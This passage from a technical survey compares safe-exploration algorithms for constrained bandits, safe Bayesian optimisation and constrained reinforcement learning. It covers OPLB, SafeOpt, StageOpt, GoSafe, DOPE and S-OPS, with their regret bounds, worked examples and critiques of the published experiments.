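In OPLB's problem, the learner observes both cost and reward, so each action narrows the bounds on its own cost. Let τ be the cost limit, c₀ the known cost of the baseline action, and g = τ − c₀ the baseline's safety margin. In every round, OPLB finds the policies whose pessimistic cost is at most τ and runs the one with the highest optimistic reward. The baseline is always among them, because its cost is known exactly.

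The new element is a pair of asymmetric confidence radii. OPLB uses the ordinary radius β for costs but multiplies the radius for rewards by

α = 1 + 2/g.

An invented example shows why equal radii are not enough. The baseline has zero reward and zero cost, and the cost limit is 0.2. Option M has reward 0.5 and cost 0.2, both of which the learner already knows. Option A has reward 0.9 and cost 0.3, and the learner's estimates of these are correct but have a width of 0.2. The best safe policy picks A two-thirds of the time and the baseline otherwise, for a reward of 0.6.

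The pessimistic cost of A is 0.5, so the learner may pick A at most 40% of the time. With equal radii, the optimistic reward of a mixture with 40% A is 0.4 × 1.1 = 0.44, below M's 0.5, so the learner picks M, collects no more data on A, and loses 0.1 per round forever. With a margin of 0.2, OPLB makes the reward radius eleven times as wide. The mixture's optimistic reward is then 0.4 × 3.1 = 1.24, so the learner plays it, and the new data on A narrow both of A's bounds.

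The proof generalises this example. Let r* be the reward of the best safe policy and w the width of its confidence interval at the ordinary radius.

1. The best policy's true cost is at most τ, so its pessimistic cost is at most τ + 2w.
2. A mixture that follows the best policy with probability η = g/(g + 2w), and the baseline otherwise, is therefore in the known-safe set.
3. The optimistic reward of this mixture is at least η·(r* + (α − 1)w).
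4. That is at least r* whenever (α − 1)g ≥ 2r*. Since r* is at most 1, α = 1 + 2/g is large enough.

OPLB picks the policy with the highest optimistic reward, so the chosen policy's optimistic reward is never below r*, as the usual analysis of optimistic learners requires. OPLB therefore explores whenever uncertainty could be lowering its reward, without a separate exploration phase.

If the baseline's cost is unknown, OPLB needs a first phase in which it repeats the baseline until it has a good estimate of the margin g. This phase takes between 16·log T/g² and 64·log T/g² rounds, or about 2,000 to 8,200 rounds for a margin of 0.3 and a run of 100,000 rounds.

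### How the safety margin affects regret

The regret of OPLB is at most order d√T/g, up to logarithms. The factor 1/g comes from the wider reward radius, which inflates the reward estimates of poor actions as well as good ones. For a multi-armed bandit with K options, a simpler version called OPB achieves regret of order √(KT)/g. OPB solves a linear program in each round. This program always has a solution that mixes at most two options, so the learner can find it by checking pairs.

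The later paper *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett, 2024) replaces the factor 1/g with (1 − r₀)/g, where r₀ is the baseline's reward. The proof above leaves out the reward the mixture earns while it follows the baseline. If that reward is counted, only the difference r* − r₀ has to be made up, so a higher baseline reward reduces the extra optimism required.

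For the multi-armed case with at least four options, Pacchiano and colleagues also prove a lower bound. If T is large enough, every algorithm has, on some problem, a regret of at least

max( √((K − 1)T)/27, 1/(6g²) ).

The second term comes from comparing two problems. In one, an option's cost is 2g above the limit. In the other, its cost is g less and it belongs in the best policy. The learner needs about 1/g² samples of the option to tell the problems apart. If the option has the higher cost, those samples use up part of the cost limit that could have gone to a better option. The constant 1/6 is unreliable because the proof uses mean rewards of up to 4, although the theorem limits them to 1. Scaling the rewards down gives a smaller constant, but the bound is still of order 1/g².

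The upper and lower bounds are far apart. The margin affects the factor multiplying √T in the upper bound, but only adds a fixed amount to the lower bound. With four options, a margin of 0.1, δ = 0.05 and a million rounds, the lower bound is 64. The upper bound is about 1.2 million, which is more than the learner could lose by earning nothing. In Zuo and Stradi's result for decision processes, a small baseline margin also adds only a fixed amount. This suggests that the upper bound is too pessimistic when some other policy has a much larger margin.

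The simulations do little to settle this. Pacchiano and colleagues tested OPB on four options and lowered the cost limit in steps to 0.2. Regret grew as the limit fell, and costs stayed within it. But the option with the highest reward had a mean cost of 0.2, so picking it every time was safe at every limit tested. The best policy therefore never had to mix options to meet the limit, and the asymmetric radii are meant to handle cases where it does.

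### What explains the difference in rates

The difference between √T and T^(2/3) regret doesn't show that updating from the first round is better than exploring first. The 2024 paper's LC-LUCB algorithm keeps the mean cost of every action within the limit, as Safe-LUCB does, and its regret is also of order √T, so OPLB's looser definition of safety doesn't explain the gap either. Instead of using random mixtures, LC-LUCB requires an action set that contains the whole line segment from the baseline to each action.

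The main difference is in the feedback. OPLB's proof requires that playing an action for its reward also gives information about that action's cost, which fails for a general matrix B. Pacchiano and colleagues therefore say that their method does not directly give a √T regret bound for Safe-LUCB's problem, except in special cases such as convex action sets with B equal to the identity.

*An Efficient Pessimistic-Optimistic Algorithm for Stochastic Linear Bandits with General Constraints* (Liu, Shi and Li, 2021) also achieves regret of order √T, but guarantees zero violation only after a number of rounds that does not depend on T.

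*Safe Quantum Stochastic Linear Bandits* (Zhang, Wu and Lin, 2026) gives a lower bound on regret of order (d − 1)√T for ordinary learners in d dimensions, which holds even when the constraints never bind. For a fixed margin, OPLB's d√T rate is therefore the best possible up to logarithmic factors, but OPLB must solve a hard optimisation problem in each round. *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* (2025) instead uses randomly perturbed estimates and simpler optimisation problems, then moves the chosen action toward the baseline until it is certified as safe. According to Zhang and colleagues, its leading regret term is of order √(d³T) for a fixed baseline, so the easier computation comes with a bound √d times larger than OPLB's.

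Safe-LUCB and OPLB both recompute the safe set in every round once they start, so neither shows how often a learner needs to update. Zhang and colleagues come closer with an algorithm for learners that can query a quantum version of the feedback. It needs only about d·log T stages and keeps every action safe with high probability. Its regret grows only polylogarithmically with T, but that rate depends on the quantum access, and the lower bound of order √T still applies with ordinary samples.

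## SafeOpt and StageOpt: expanding the safe set during or before optimisation

Safe-LUCB and OPLB assume linear rewards and costs, but a robot's performance is rarely linear in its controller settings. Making a controller slightly stiffer may help the robot follow its path, but making it much stiffer may cause vibrations that break the robot. Safe Bayesian optimisation replaces the linear model with the weaker assumption that similar settings give similar results.

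Each candidate is a list of policy parameters, and each evaluation is an experiment with that policy on the real system. The learner has to find good parameters in few experiments without running an unsafe policy. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, which alternates between enlarging the known-safe set and searching it for the best policy. A later algorithm, StageOpt, enlarges the set first and then searches it. The theorems for SafeOpt and StageOpt bound the number of experiments needed to find a policy close to the best reachable one. Neither algorithm aims at low regret, as *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) points out.

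### Predicting policies nobody has tried

Both algorithms model the unknown function as a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. Its kernel k(x,x′) gives the covariance between the function's values at policies x and x′, which is usually high for similar policies and near zero for very different ones. After each experiment, the learner updates the distribution and obtains a predicted value μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for every policy x.

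Suppose the standard deviation is 1 for every policy at the start and the measurement noise has variance 0.01. Testing a policy once lowers its standard deviation to 0.10. The standard deviation falls to 0.45 for a policy whose value has a correlation of 0.9 with that of the tested policy, and only to 0.87 if the correlation is 0.5.

The confidence interval is μ(x) ± β_t·σ(x). In the theorems, the multiplier β_t depends on three quantities: the permitted failure probability δ, a measure γ_t of how much can be learned about the function from t samples, and a bound B on the function's norm. The norm is large if the function takes large values or varies faster than expected under the kernel.

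### The safe seed and what the learner can reach from it

The learner starts from a safe seed S₀, which roboticists can often get from simulation or experience (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016, *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*).

In the original version of SafeOpt there is a single function f, a performance score that must never fall below a threshold h. Sui and colleagues assume that f is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that it changes by at most L per unit of distance. If ℓ(x) is a lower confidence bound on f(x), then every policy x′ with

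ℓ(x) − L·d(x,x′) ≥ h

is also safe, where d is the distance between the two policies.

In an invented example, a controller has a dial that runs from 0 to 11. Its score changes by at most 1 between adjacent settings and must stay at or above 0.

| Setting | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True score | 2 | 2.6 | 3 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 4 |

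The seed is setting 0. If measurements are exact, its score of 2 certifies settings 1 and 2. Setting 2 has a score of 3, which certifies everything up to 5, and setting 5 then certifies 6. The expansion ends there, because setting 6's score of 0.4 is too low to certify setting 7. The learner can find setting 2 but never setting 11, although every setting between them is safe.

Sui and colleagues define this limit with a reachability operator. If the learner can measure f only up to an error ε, one round of expansion turns a set S into

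R_ε(S) = S ∪ { x : some x′ in S has f(x′) − ε − L·d(x′,x) ≥ h }.

Repeating this until nothing changes gives the reachable set R̄_ε(S₀), and the best score in that set is the benchmark for SafeOpt. With an error of 0.3 in the example, expansion already stops at setting 5. A finer dial with quarter steps would get the learner past 6 if measurements were exact, but not with an error of 0.3, because 0.4 − 0.3 is less than 0.25. A safe stretch with too thin a margin can therefore keep a learner from reaching good policies.

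### SafeOpt: expanding and optimising in turn

At every step, SafeOpt does the following.

1. It computes the confidence interval of every policy and intersects it with all earlier intervals for that policy, which gives a lower bound ℓ_t(x) and an upper bound u_t(x).
2. It computes the known-safe set S_t by applying the Lipschitz rule to every policy in the previous set.
3. It finds the potential maximisers, the policies in S_t whose upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound in S_t.
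4. It finds the potential expanders, the policies in S_t that would certify at least one new policy if their true score equalled their upper bound.
5. It runs the policy with the widest interval among the maximisers and expanders.

The intersection prevents the known-safe set from shrinking, which C-UCRL doesn't guarantee. The last step determines how the learner divides its time. Suppose the dial learner has certified settings 0 to 5. Setting 2 is a potential maximiser with an interval 0.4 wide, and setting 5 is a potential expander with an interval 0.9 wide. The learner runs setting 5 until its interval is narrower than 0.4 or setting 6 becomes available, and only then considers setting 2 again.

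SafeOpt recomputes the safe set at every step, but the set grows only when there is enough data to certify a new policy as safe. Sui and colleagues call the periods between these expansions "stages". A stage resembles an epoch, but it ends when a new policy can be certified rather than on a fixed schedule. More recent methods, including those in *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) and *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026), still use the same sets and update them at every step.

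Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SafeOpt runs only safe policies and finds one within ε of the benchmark after at most t* steps. Here t* is the smallest number that satisfies

t*/(β²·γ) ≥ C·(|R̄₀(S₀)| + 1)/ε², with C = 8/log(1 + σ⁻²),

where β and γ take their values at step t*, σ² is the noise variance, and |R̄₀(S₀)| is the number of policies reachable with exact measurements. The proof shows that once every expander's interval is narrower than ε, either the next experiment certifies a new policy or the learner has already certified the whole reachable set. The set can grow at most once for each reachable policy, which explains why their number appears in the bound. A finer dial may extend the reachable set, but it also raises this worst-case bound.

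Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with Safe-UCB, which always runs the certified policy with the highest upper bound. In simulations, they drew 100 random functions on a 50 × 50 grid and ran each algorithm for 100 steps from 100 seeds per function. SafeOpt came closer on average to the best reachable score. Safe-UCB sometimes got stuck because its selection rule does not favour low-scoring policies at the edge of the safe set, even where testing them would have led to better ones. SafeOpt deliberately tests policies at the edge, while OPLB deals with a similar problem by inflating its reward estimates.

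### StageOpt: expanding first

A single score is often a poor measure of safety. Berkenkamp and colleagues give the example of an aggressive controller that tracks its path accurately but overshoots and exceeds the limits on its inputs. They extended SafeOpt to safety functions separate from the reward. Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018), in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, also use a reward function f and n safety functions g_i, each with a threshold h_i and a Lipschitz constant L_i. StageOpt works in two stages:

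- **Expansion.** The learner updates the known-safe set as in SafeOpt, but always runs the expander with the widest safety interval. It does this for T₀ steps or until all these intervals are narrower than ε.
- **Optimisation.** The learner runs the policy in the known-safe set with the highest upper bound on reward, for the remaining T₁ steps.

This is a schedule with one switch. In the pseudocode, the learner stops updating the set after the switch. Sui and colleagues remark that the set could still grow, but they consider this unlikely. The only drawback of switching too early is that good policies may be left outside the set. It can't make the learner unsafe, because the learner chooses only certified policies in both stages.

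The first theorem covers expansion. It assumes noise of scale σ, and intervals with the multiplier

β_t = B + σ·√(2(γ_{t−1} + 1 + log(1/δ))).

With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy the learner runs is safe, and after t* steps the known-safe set includes everything reachable with error ε. The condition for t* is the same as for SafeOpt, except that γ is now calculated for n samples per step, one for each safety function.

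The second theorem covers optimisation inside that region. Let Y be the smallest number of steps that satisfies

(4√2/√Y)·(B√γ_Y + σ·√(2γ_Y(γ_Y + 1 + log(1/δ)))) ≤ ζ.

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner finds a policy whose reward is within ζ of the best in the region. The long bracket equals β√γ, so the condition simplifies to Y/(β²γ) ≥ 32/ζ².

The size of the reachable region appears only in the bound for expansion. If ε and ζ are equal, 200 policies are reachable, and the noise variance is 0.0025, the bound for expansion is about eight times the one for optimisation, ignoring differences in β and γ. With ε = 0.1 and B at least 1, t* would exceed 26,000 experiments. That is too many to run on a patient or a fragile robot, so in practice the learner needs a stopping rule based on the data. The rule with ε is one such rule, and it doesn't require knowing the size of the reachable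 region in advance.

### What separation gains and what it wastes

When safety and reward are different functions, SafeOpt compares the widths of their confidence intervals to decide which policy to run next. Recording the reward in centimetres instead of metres would make its intervals a hundred times wider, and the learner would run policies with uncertain rewards instead of those at the edge of the safe set. A designer can rescale the functions, but has to decide how much uncertainty about reward should count the same as a given amount of uncertainty about safety.

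StageOpt avoids this comparison because it compares only safety intervals during expansion and only reward intervals during optimisation. It still compares the safety functions with one another, so a designer who limits both temperature and force has to put them on a common scale.

Separating the two stages also allows each to use a different kind of feedback. Doctors could ask a patient only about comfort during expansion, then measure the treatment's benefit during optimisation. The optimisation stage can use other algorithms, including ones that learn from preferences between two options instead of numerical scores.

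The disadvantage is greatest when the best policy lies near the seed. In the dial example, StageOpt would first test settings 5 and 6, although the best reachable setting is 2. If the experiments ran out during expansion, it would never have searched for a high reward. SafeOpt also tests policies at the edge, because it selects expanders regardless of whether the policies beyond them could have high rewards, but it returns to promising policies along the way. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019) address this waste more directly with an add-on to an ordinary optimiser. It explores the safe set only when it needs to learn whether the optimiser's suggested decisions are safe.

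### The comparison on synthetic functions

Sui and colleagues tested StageOpt on random functions over a 25 × 25 grid, with either one or three safety functions. They drew 30 combinations of reward and safety functions per setting and ran each for 100 steps from 10 random seeds. StageOpt switched to optimisation once the safe set had not grown for 10 steps, or after 80 steps at the latest.

StageOpt's safe set grew at least as fast as SafeOpt's, and StageOpt found high rewards sooner. The sets grew at similar rates for the first 40 steps. In a simpler test with one safety function, the two algorithms performed about equally well.

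The design favoured StageOpt in two ways. First, the safety functions had a tenth of the reward's amplitude, and SafeOpt's comparison of widths works badly in that situation. Second, the safe regions were probably small. Each threshold was half a standard deviation above the mean, so about 31% of points would meet one constraint and about 3% would meet three independent ones. StageOpt could finish expanding early and use the remaining steps for optimisation. A test with a large safe region and the best policy close to the seed would have been harder for StageOpt.

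They also tested constrained expected improvement, which looks for the largest expected gain in reward among points that are probably safe. Its safety guarantee applies to each step separately, so they set the permitted failure probability per step to 0.1/100 to cover the whole run. With this limit, the algorithm was so conservative that it missed the best point.

### Spinal cord stimulation

One intended application of both algorithms is electrical stimulation of an injured spinal cord. A good choice of electrodes can help a patient move, while a bad one may cause pain and set back recovery.

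Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on recordings of muscle activity in rats with spinal cord injuries. The data came from 351 stimulations with 126 electrode configurations, and each algorithm ran for 300 steps. An optimistic algorithm without a safety rule soon chose unsafe configurations. SafeOpt and Safe-UCB explored a large part of the reachable set and had higher average responses.

A live experiment used a version of StageOpt that learns from preferences to choose electrode patterns for one patient with tetraplegia, the paralysis of all four limbs. Over 10 weeks, the patient tried to grip in 564 trials while receiving stimulation from a 32-channel electrode. The team exhaustively searched a narrow range of frequencies and amplitudes. StageOpt chose no unsafe pattern. After 300 to 400 iterations, the physicians were confident that it had covered the whole safe region, and after about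 400, the fitted utility curve rose above the physicians' own best choice.

This is encouraging evidence of safety but weaker evidence about the schedule, because there was only one patient and no other algorithm for comparison. Sui and colleagues also acknowledge that their model assumes the patient's response to stimulation does not change over time. If the patient recovered some grip during the 10 weeks, that could account for part of the improvement. The late gain in utility does fit a two-stage method, which allows poor results while it expands the safe set.

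### Bounds and constants that nobody knows

The guarantees need valid confidence intervals, but *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) found that practical implementations don't use them. In the original SafeOpt theorem, the multiplier that sets the intervals' width is about 170 with γ = 1, ten samples and δ = 0.1. Intervals that wide would prevent the safe set from expanding, so programmers choose a constant such as 2, 3 or 4 instead, and the proof no longer applies.

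Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on a random function with the multiplier set to 2. They gave it a valid Lipschitz constant, 10% above the function's steepest slope. Even so, 2,862 runs included an unsafe evaluation.

Tighter formulas now exist, including the one in the StageOpt theorems, but they have their own conditions. According to Fiedler and colleagues, the StageOpt formula requires the model's noise variance to be at least 1, but the StageOpt simulations use 0.0025. For lower variances, Fiedler and colleagues give a formula that divides σ by the model's noise standard deviation. If the model uses the true noise level, the factor in front of the square root is then 1 instead of 0.05, so the valid intervals are wider than the theorem's formula gives.

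All these formulas also need the bound B on the norm, and Fiedler and colleagues know of no way to derive it from ordinary engineering knowledge. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) presents a method that overestimates the norm from data, with a safety proof.

The Lipschitz constant is also a problem. In their 2015 simulations, Sui and colleagues estimated it from random functions drawn from the same process as the test functions, which is impossible for a real robot. Estimating it by experiment is circular, because the experiments would already have to be safe. One alternative is to drop the Lipschitz rule and certify a policy whenever its own lower confidence bound is above the threshold. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) does this on flying robots, and Sui and colleagues describe the same change for StageOpt. Safety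 then depends entirely on the Gaussian process confidence intervals, and therefore on B. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) notes that one such version also loses its exploration guarantee.

Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, recommend the opposite choice. The safety of their algorithm, LoSBO, depends on a known Lipschitz constant and a known bound on the noise. LoSBO uses the Gaussian process only to decide which safe policy to try next, so a badly chosen multiplier can slow it down but can't make it unsafe. This seems the better choice where engineers understand the physics well enough to say how fast performance can change; otherwise, LoSBO's guarantee has no firmer basis than SafeOpt's.

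### Safe regions cut off from the seed

Even with perfect constants, SafeOpt and StageOpt can't cross a stretch of unsafe policies, because both certify new policies only from neighbours they have already certified. Changing the schedule of expansion and optimisation doesn't help. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* avoids the problem by assuming a richer safe seed, which the designer must supply.

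*Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) instead tests safety with what it calls an optimistic upper bound, which allows the search to reach separate regions. Its guarantee covers each step separately, with a probability α that the designer picks. However, under the stated condition, the bound's multiplier can be positive only if α is below one half. With α = 0.9, the multiplier must be negative, so the "upper" bound lies below the predicted value and the test is no longer optimistic.

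*GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) uses the fact that a robot experiment takes time, so the learner can interrupt it. The method records safety for pairs of a policy and a starting state, and proceeds as follows.

1. The learner runs SafeOpt from the usual starting state until it can make no further progress.
2. It runs certified policies from other starting states that it can show to be safe. This tells it which policies can serve as backups from which states.
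3. It tries policies from outside the known-safe set. If the robot reaches the border of the states for which a backup exists, the learner switches to a backup. If a trial ends without interruption, the policy joins the set, and SafeOpt continues from there.

GoSafe provably keeps the robot safe throughout with probability at least 1 − δ. It also finds the best policy overall, up to an error ε, if the robot's path under that policy never touches the border of the states that the learner can certify. If the path does touch the border, the learner keeps interrupting the policy, even though it would have been safe.

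Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a Furuta pendulum, a pole that a rotating arm has to keep upright, and tuned two controller parameters. After 20 steps of SafeOpt and 100 steps of learning about backups, the global search found a second safe region with a slightly better controller. The pole never fell. In two runs, constrained expected improvement found a similar controller after 28 and 18 steps, but with 10 and 7 failures. GoSafe avoided those failures but needed many more experiments, and most of its trials in the global search ended early.

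The experiment used a constant multiplier of 3, so the formal guarantee didn't apply. GoSafe also works only if the danger builds up slowly enough for a backup to prevent it. That may be true of a tilting pole, but a painful electrical pulse does its harm before anyone can respond.

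## OptPess-LP, DOPE and S-OPS: updating the safe set before every episode

SafeOpt and StageOpt treat each policy as a point with an unknown score. When an environment has a limited number of states and actions, the learner can instead estimate the environment itself and use that estimate to calculate any policy's cost. C-UCRL does this with transition probabilities given in advance. OptPess-LP, DOPE and S-OPS have to learn them and recompute which policies are safe before every episode.

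The learner acts for K episodes of H steps each in an environment with S states and A actions. Each step has a reward and a cost between 0 and 1, and the expected total cost of an episode must not exceed a limit τ. The learner is given a baseline policy and its expected total cost c₀, so the safety margin g = τ − c₀ is also known.

### OptPess-LP: treating doubt about transitions as a cost

Suppose an episode has H = 10 steps and a policy's first action leads to a dangerous state with probability 0.1. Each of the nine remaining steps in that state has a cost of 1, so the expected cost is 0.9. If the true probability is 0.2, the expected cost is 1.8. An error in one probability can therefore change the expected total cost by almost H times the error.

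C-UCRL can use the upper end of every cost interval because that is the worst case for every policy. Transitions have no common worst case, since a next state that is expensive under one policy may be harmless under another. OptPess-LP (optimistic pessimism with linear programming), by Liu and colleagues, gets around this by adding an extra cost to every state-action pair whose transitions are still uncertain. Its pessimistic cost for a pair at a given step of the episode is

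ĉ + (1 + HS)·β, with β = √(Z/N).

Here ĉ is the average observed cost, N is the number of samples, and Z is a logarithm that includes K, the number of episodes, so the learner must know K in advance. The 1 allows for the error in ĉ, and the HS allows for errors in the S next-state probabilities. Each probability may be off by β, which can change the remaining cost by up to Hβ.

Before every episode, the learner does the following.

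1. It calculates the baseline's pessimistic cost in the estimated model. If the result is at least halfway between c₀ and τ, it runs the baseline.
2. Otherwise, its known-safe set contains every policy with a pessimistic cost of at most τ.
3. It solves a linear program to find the policy in this set with the highest optimistic reward, and runs it.

The learner repeats the first check each time, so it returns to the baseline if new data push the baseline's pessimistic cost back up.

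The bonus that makes rewards optimistic is 1 + 4H/g times as large as the cost penalty. OPLB uses a larger bonus for the same purpose in bandits, where the factor is 1 + 2/g. Here 2/g becomes 4H/g because the total reward can reach H instead of 1 and the first check guarantees only half of the baseline's margin.

### DOPE: optimism about transitions

OptPess-LP evaluates all policies in one estimated model, whereas DOPE (doubly optimistic and pessimistic exploration), by Bura and colleagues, keeps every transition model that fits the data. Before each episode, DOPE chooses a policy and a model together to maximise the optimistic reward in that model while keeping the pessimistic cost in the same model within τ. It does this by solving a larger linear program whose unknowns are the probabilities of each combination of state, action and next state at each step.

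The learner could choose a model in which it rarely reaches the dangerous states, but the cost penalty stops this from making its policy unsafe. Let β̄ be the sum of the confidence widths for all next states of a state-action pair. Changing one model in the set into another moves at most β̄ of probability between the pair's next states, and each unit moved changes the remaining cost by at most H. DOPE adds H·β̄ to the pair's cost, so the true cost of a policy is at most its pessimistic cost in the chosen model. Bura and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − 5δ, every policy the learner runs is safe.

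As in C-UCRL, the linear program may have no solution at first. DOPE therefore runs the baseline for a fixed number of episodes, of order S²AH⁴/g², and then switches permanently to the program. OptPess-LP makes the same kind of switch, but its timing depends on the data.

### Why the chosen policies supply enough data

The proofs for OptPess-LP and DOPE give √K bounds and, unlike the proof of C-UCRL's T^(3/4) bound, count the data from every policy the learner runs.

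1. Because of the large reward bonus, the chosen policy looks at least as good as the best safe policy really is. The learner therefore loses, at most, the gap between how good its policy looks and how good it is.
2. That gap comes only from uncertainty about the pairs the policy visits. It is at most B times the expected sum of 1/√N over the steps of the episode, where B reflects the size of the bonus.
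3. The learner then runs this same policy, so it collects samples from those pairs in the same proportions. Apart from random fluctuations of order √K, it can replace the expected sums by sums over the visits it actually made.
4. A pair that receives n visits contributes about 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√n, which is less than 2√n. There are SAH combinations of state, action and step, and HK visits in all. The total is largest when the visits are spread evenly, and then it is 2H√(SAK).
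5. Multiplying by B gives the regret. For OptPess-LP, B is of order H²S/g, so the regret is of order H³√(S³AK)/g.

With three states, two actions and six steps, the total in the fourth step is at most about 2,940 after 10,000 episodes, or 0.29 per episode. After 40,000 episodes, the bound is 0.15 per episode.

A pair that the chosen policy avoids adds nothing to the loss, however uncertain the learner is about it. If the pair could matter for the best policy, its large bonus will eventually lead the learner to visit it. So the baseline doesn't have to visit every pair, unlike in C-UCRL. The argument also holds without an update before every episode, as long as the counts are reasonably current. If no count more than doubles between updates, each term grows by a factor of at most √2.

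### The bounds and a later improvement

*Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes OptPess-LP as the first algorithm with regret below order K and no violations when transitions are unknown. The paper's own algorithm, DOPE+, has a smaller regret bound than DOPE's. The last column of the table gives each formula's value, without constants and logarithms, for H = 10, S = 21, A = 2, g = 4 and a million episodes. For comparison, a learner that earned no reward would have a regret of at most 10 million.

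| Algorithm | Regret, up to logarithms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | H³√(S³AK)/g | 34 million |
| DOPE | H³S√(AK)/g | 7.4 million |
| DOPE+ | H^2.5·S√(AK)/g | 2.3 million |
| Lower bound, even without a cost limit | H^1.5·√(SAK) | 0.2 million |

DOPE's bound is a factor of √S better than OptPess-LP's. The improvement seems to come from narrower confidence widths, although Bura and colleagues emphasize DOPE's second use of optimism. OptPess-LP uses the same width for every next-state probability, so the widths add up to S/√N. DOPE's widths depend on the estimated variance of each probability. Most next states must have small probabilities, and therefore small variances, so the widths add up to only about √(S/N). Yu and colleagues also attribute the improvement to a tighter penalty.

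DOPE+ tightens the penalty again. The analysis of DOPE assumes that a wrong transition can change the remaining total by H at every step. But the total over an episode lies between 0 and H, so the variances contributed by the individual steps can add up to at most H². A typical step therefore contributes a standard deviation of about √H instead of H. When the baseline's margin is a fixed share of H, the bound for DOPE+ exceeds the lower bound by a factor of √S.

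The drawback is that the new penalty has very large constants. Its main term has a factor of 8√H where the old one, as Yu and colleagues write it, has 2H, so the new term is smaller only if H exceeds 16. Another term is 10,000·H²S² times a squared logarithm, divided by the number of visits. In the example, with δ = 0.05, this term stays above 1 until a pair has received more than 200 billion visits. A learner with this penalty could not certify any policy in a million episodes. To use DOPE+ at this scale, a programmer would have to shrink the constants, and the proof would no longer apply.

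Yu and colleagues also found a small error in the proof for DOPE. The proof relies on the penalty never rising as data accumulate, so that the baseline stays certified once it is certified. But the penalty can rise because it depends on the estimated probabilities. They fix the proof by replacing the sum of the widths with a slightly larger quantity that depends only on the number of visits and never increases.

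### DOPE's experiments

Bura and colleagues compared DOPE with OptPess-LP and with OptCMDP, an optimistic learner without safe exploration, in three small simulated problems. They averaged each result over 20 runs.

| Problem | States | Steps per episode | What has a cost | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring of states | 3 | 6 | Staying put | 3 |
| Media streaming | 21 | 10 | Using the fast service | 5 |
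| Inventory control | 7 | 7 | Buying and storing goods | 3.5, after scaling |

In the streaming problem, a wireless station fills a device's buffer, which holds up to 20 packets. The fast service delivers a packet with probability 0.9 per step and the slow one with probability 0.1. The learner tries to keep the buffer from emptying while using the fast service at most five times per episode on average. The baselines were the best policies under a stricter limit, which was 20% of the real one according to the main text and 10% according to parts of the appendix.

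DOPE and OptPess-LP never exceeded the limit in any of the three problems, while OptCMDP exceeded it in all of them. DOPE's regret grew linearly while it ran the baseline and then followed a √K curve. OptPess-LP's regret stayed linear for a long time in the ring problem and throughout the runs on the other two. OptCMDP lost less reward than DOPE in the streaming and inventory problems because DOPE explores more conservatively. Less conservative baselines reduced DOPE's regret slightly.

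According to the formulas, OptPess-LP did so badly because it takes so long to leave the baseline. In a run of a million episodes with δ = 0.05, a baseline at 20% of the limit, and accurate estimates, it would need about 219,000 episodes to leave the baseline in the ring problem and 32 million in the streaming problem, even if the baseline visited the same pairs in every episode. Under the same assumptions, the condition in DOPE's proof holds after about 7,300 episodes in the ring problem.

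Most of this difference again comes from the confidence widths. Moves in the ring always succeed, so the estimated variances are zero and DOPE's transition widths shrink like 1/N instead of 1/√N. The experiments don't include OptPess-LP with DOPE's widths, so they can't show how much optimism about transitions contributes.

The ring problem also has a misprint. Staying in state 1, 2 or 3 has an "objective cost" of 1, 2 or 3, which the learner is supposed to minimise. The best policy would then be to keep moving, which has zero objective cost and zero constraint cost, so the limit would be irrelevant. The problem makes sense if these numbers are rewards. The best safe policy then goes to state 3 and stays there for three steps, earning 9 per episode, while the baseline at 20% of the limit earns 1.8.

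### S-OPS: mixing a new policy with the baseline

OptPess-LP and DOPE are given the baseline's exact cost, but they still run the baseline for many episodes at the start. This is because they evaluate it in an estimated model, where it looks unsafe until they have collected enough data. S-OPS (safe optimistic policy search), which Stradi and co-authors introduced in 2025, uses the known cost directly, so it can try a new policy in the first episode. It also allows the rewards to change arbitrarily from one episode to the next.

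As Zuo and Stradi describe it, S-OPS works in three steps before each episode.

1. It updates a candidate policy that has earned well so far and that could be safe, meaning that its cost stays within the limit under the most favourable plausible values. The candidate may in fact be unsafe.
2. It calculates a pessimistic cost w for the candidate, which is never more than H.
3. If w is at most τ, it runs the candidate. Otherwise it runs the baseline with probability

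   λ = (w − τ)/(w − c₀)

   and the candidate with probability 1 − λ, keeping to the selected policy for the whole episode.

The expected cost is then at most λc₀ + (1 − λ)w, which equals τ. With H = 10, a limit of 5 and a baseline cost of 1, a learner with no data has w = 10 and λ = 5/9, so it runs an untested candidate in four of the first nine episodes on average. Once w has fallen to 6, λ is 1/5. If the baseline had a cost of 4.5 instead of 1, a learner with w = 10 could run the untested candidate in only one episode out of eleven on average.

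Only the random choice between the two policies is safe here. The candidate's true cost might be 10, and whenever it is selected, it runs from start to finish. This is allowed because the limit applies to expected cost.

The original analysis of S-OPS gave a regret bound proportional to 1/g² for margins below 1. Zuo and Stradi reduce this to 1/g without changing the algorithm. The improvement comes from rearranging the formula for λ into

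λ·g = (1 − λ)·(w − τ).

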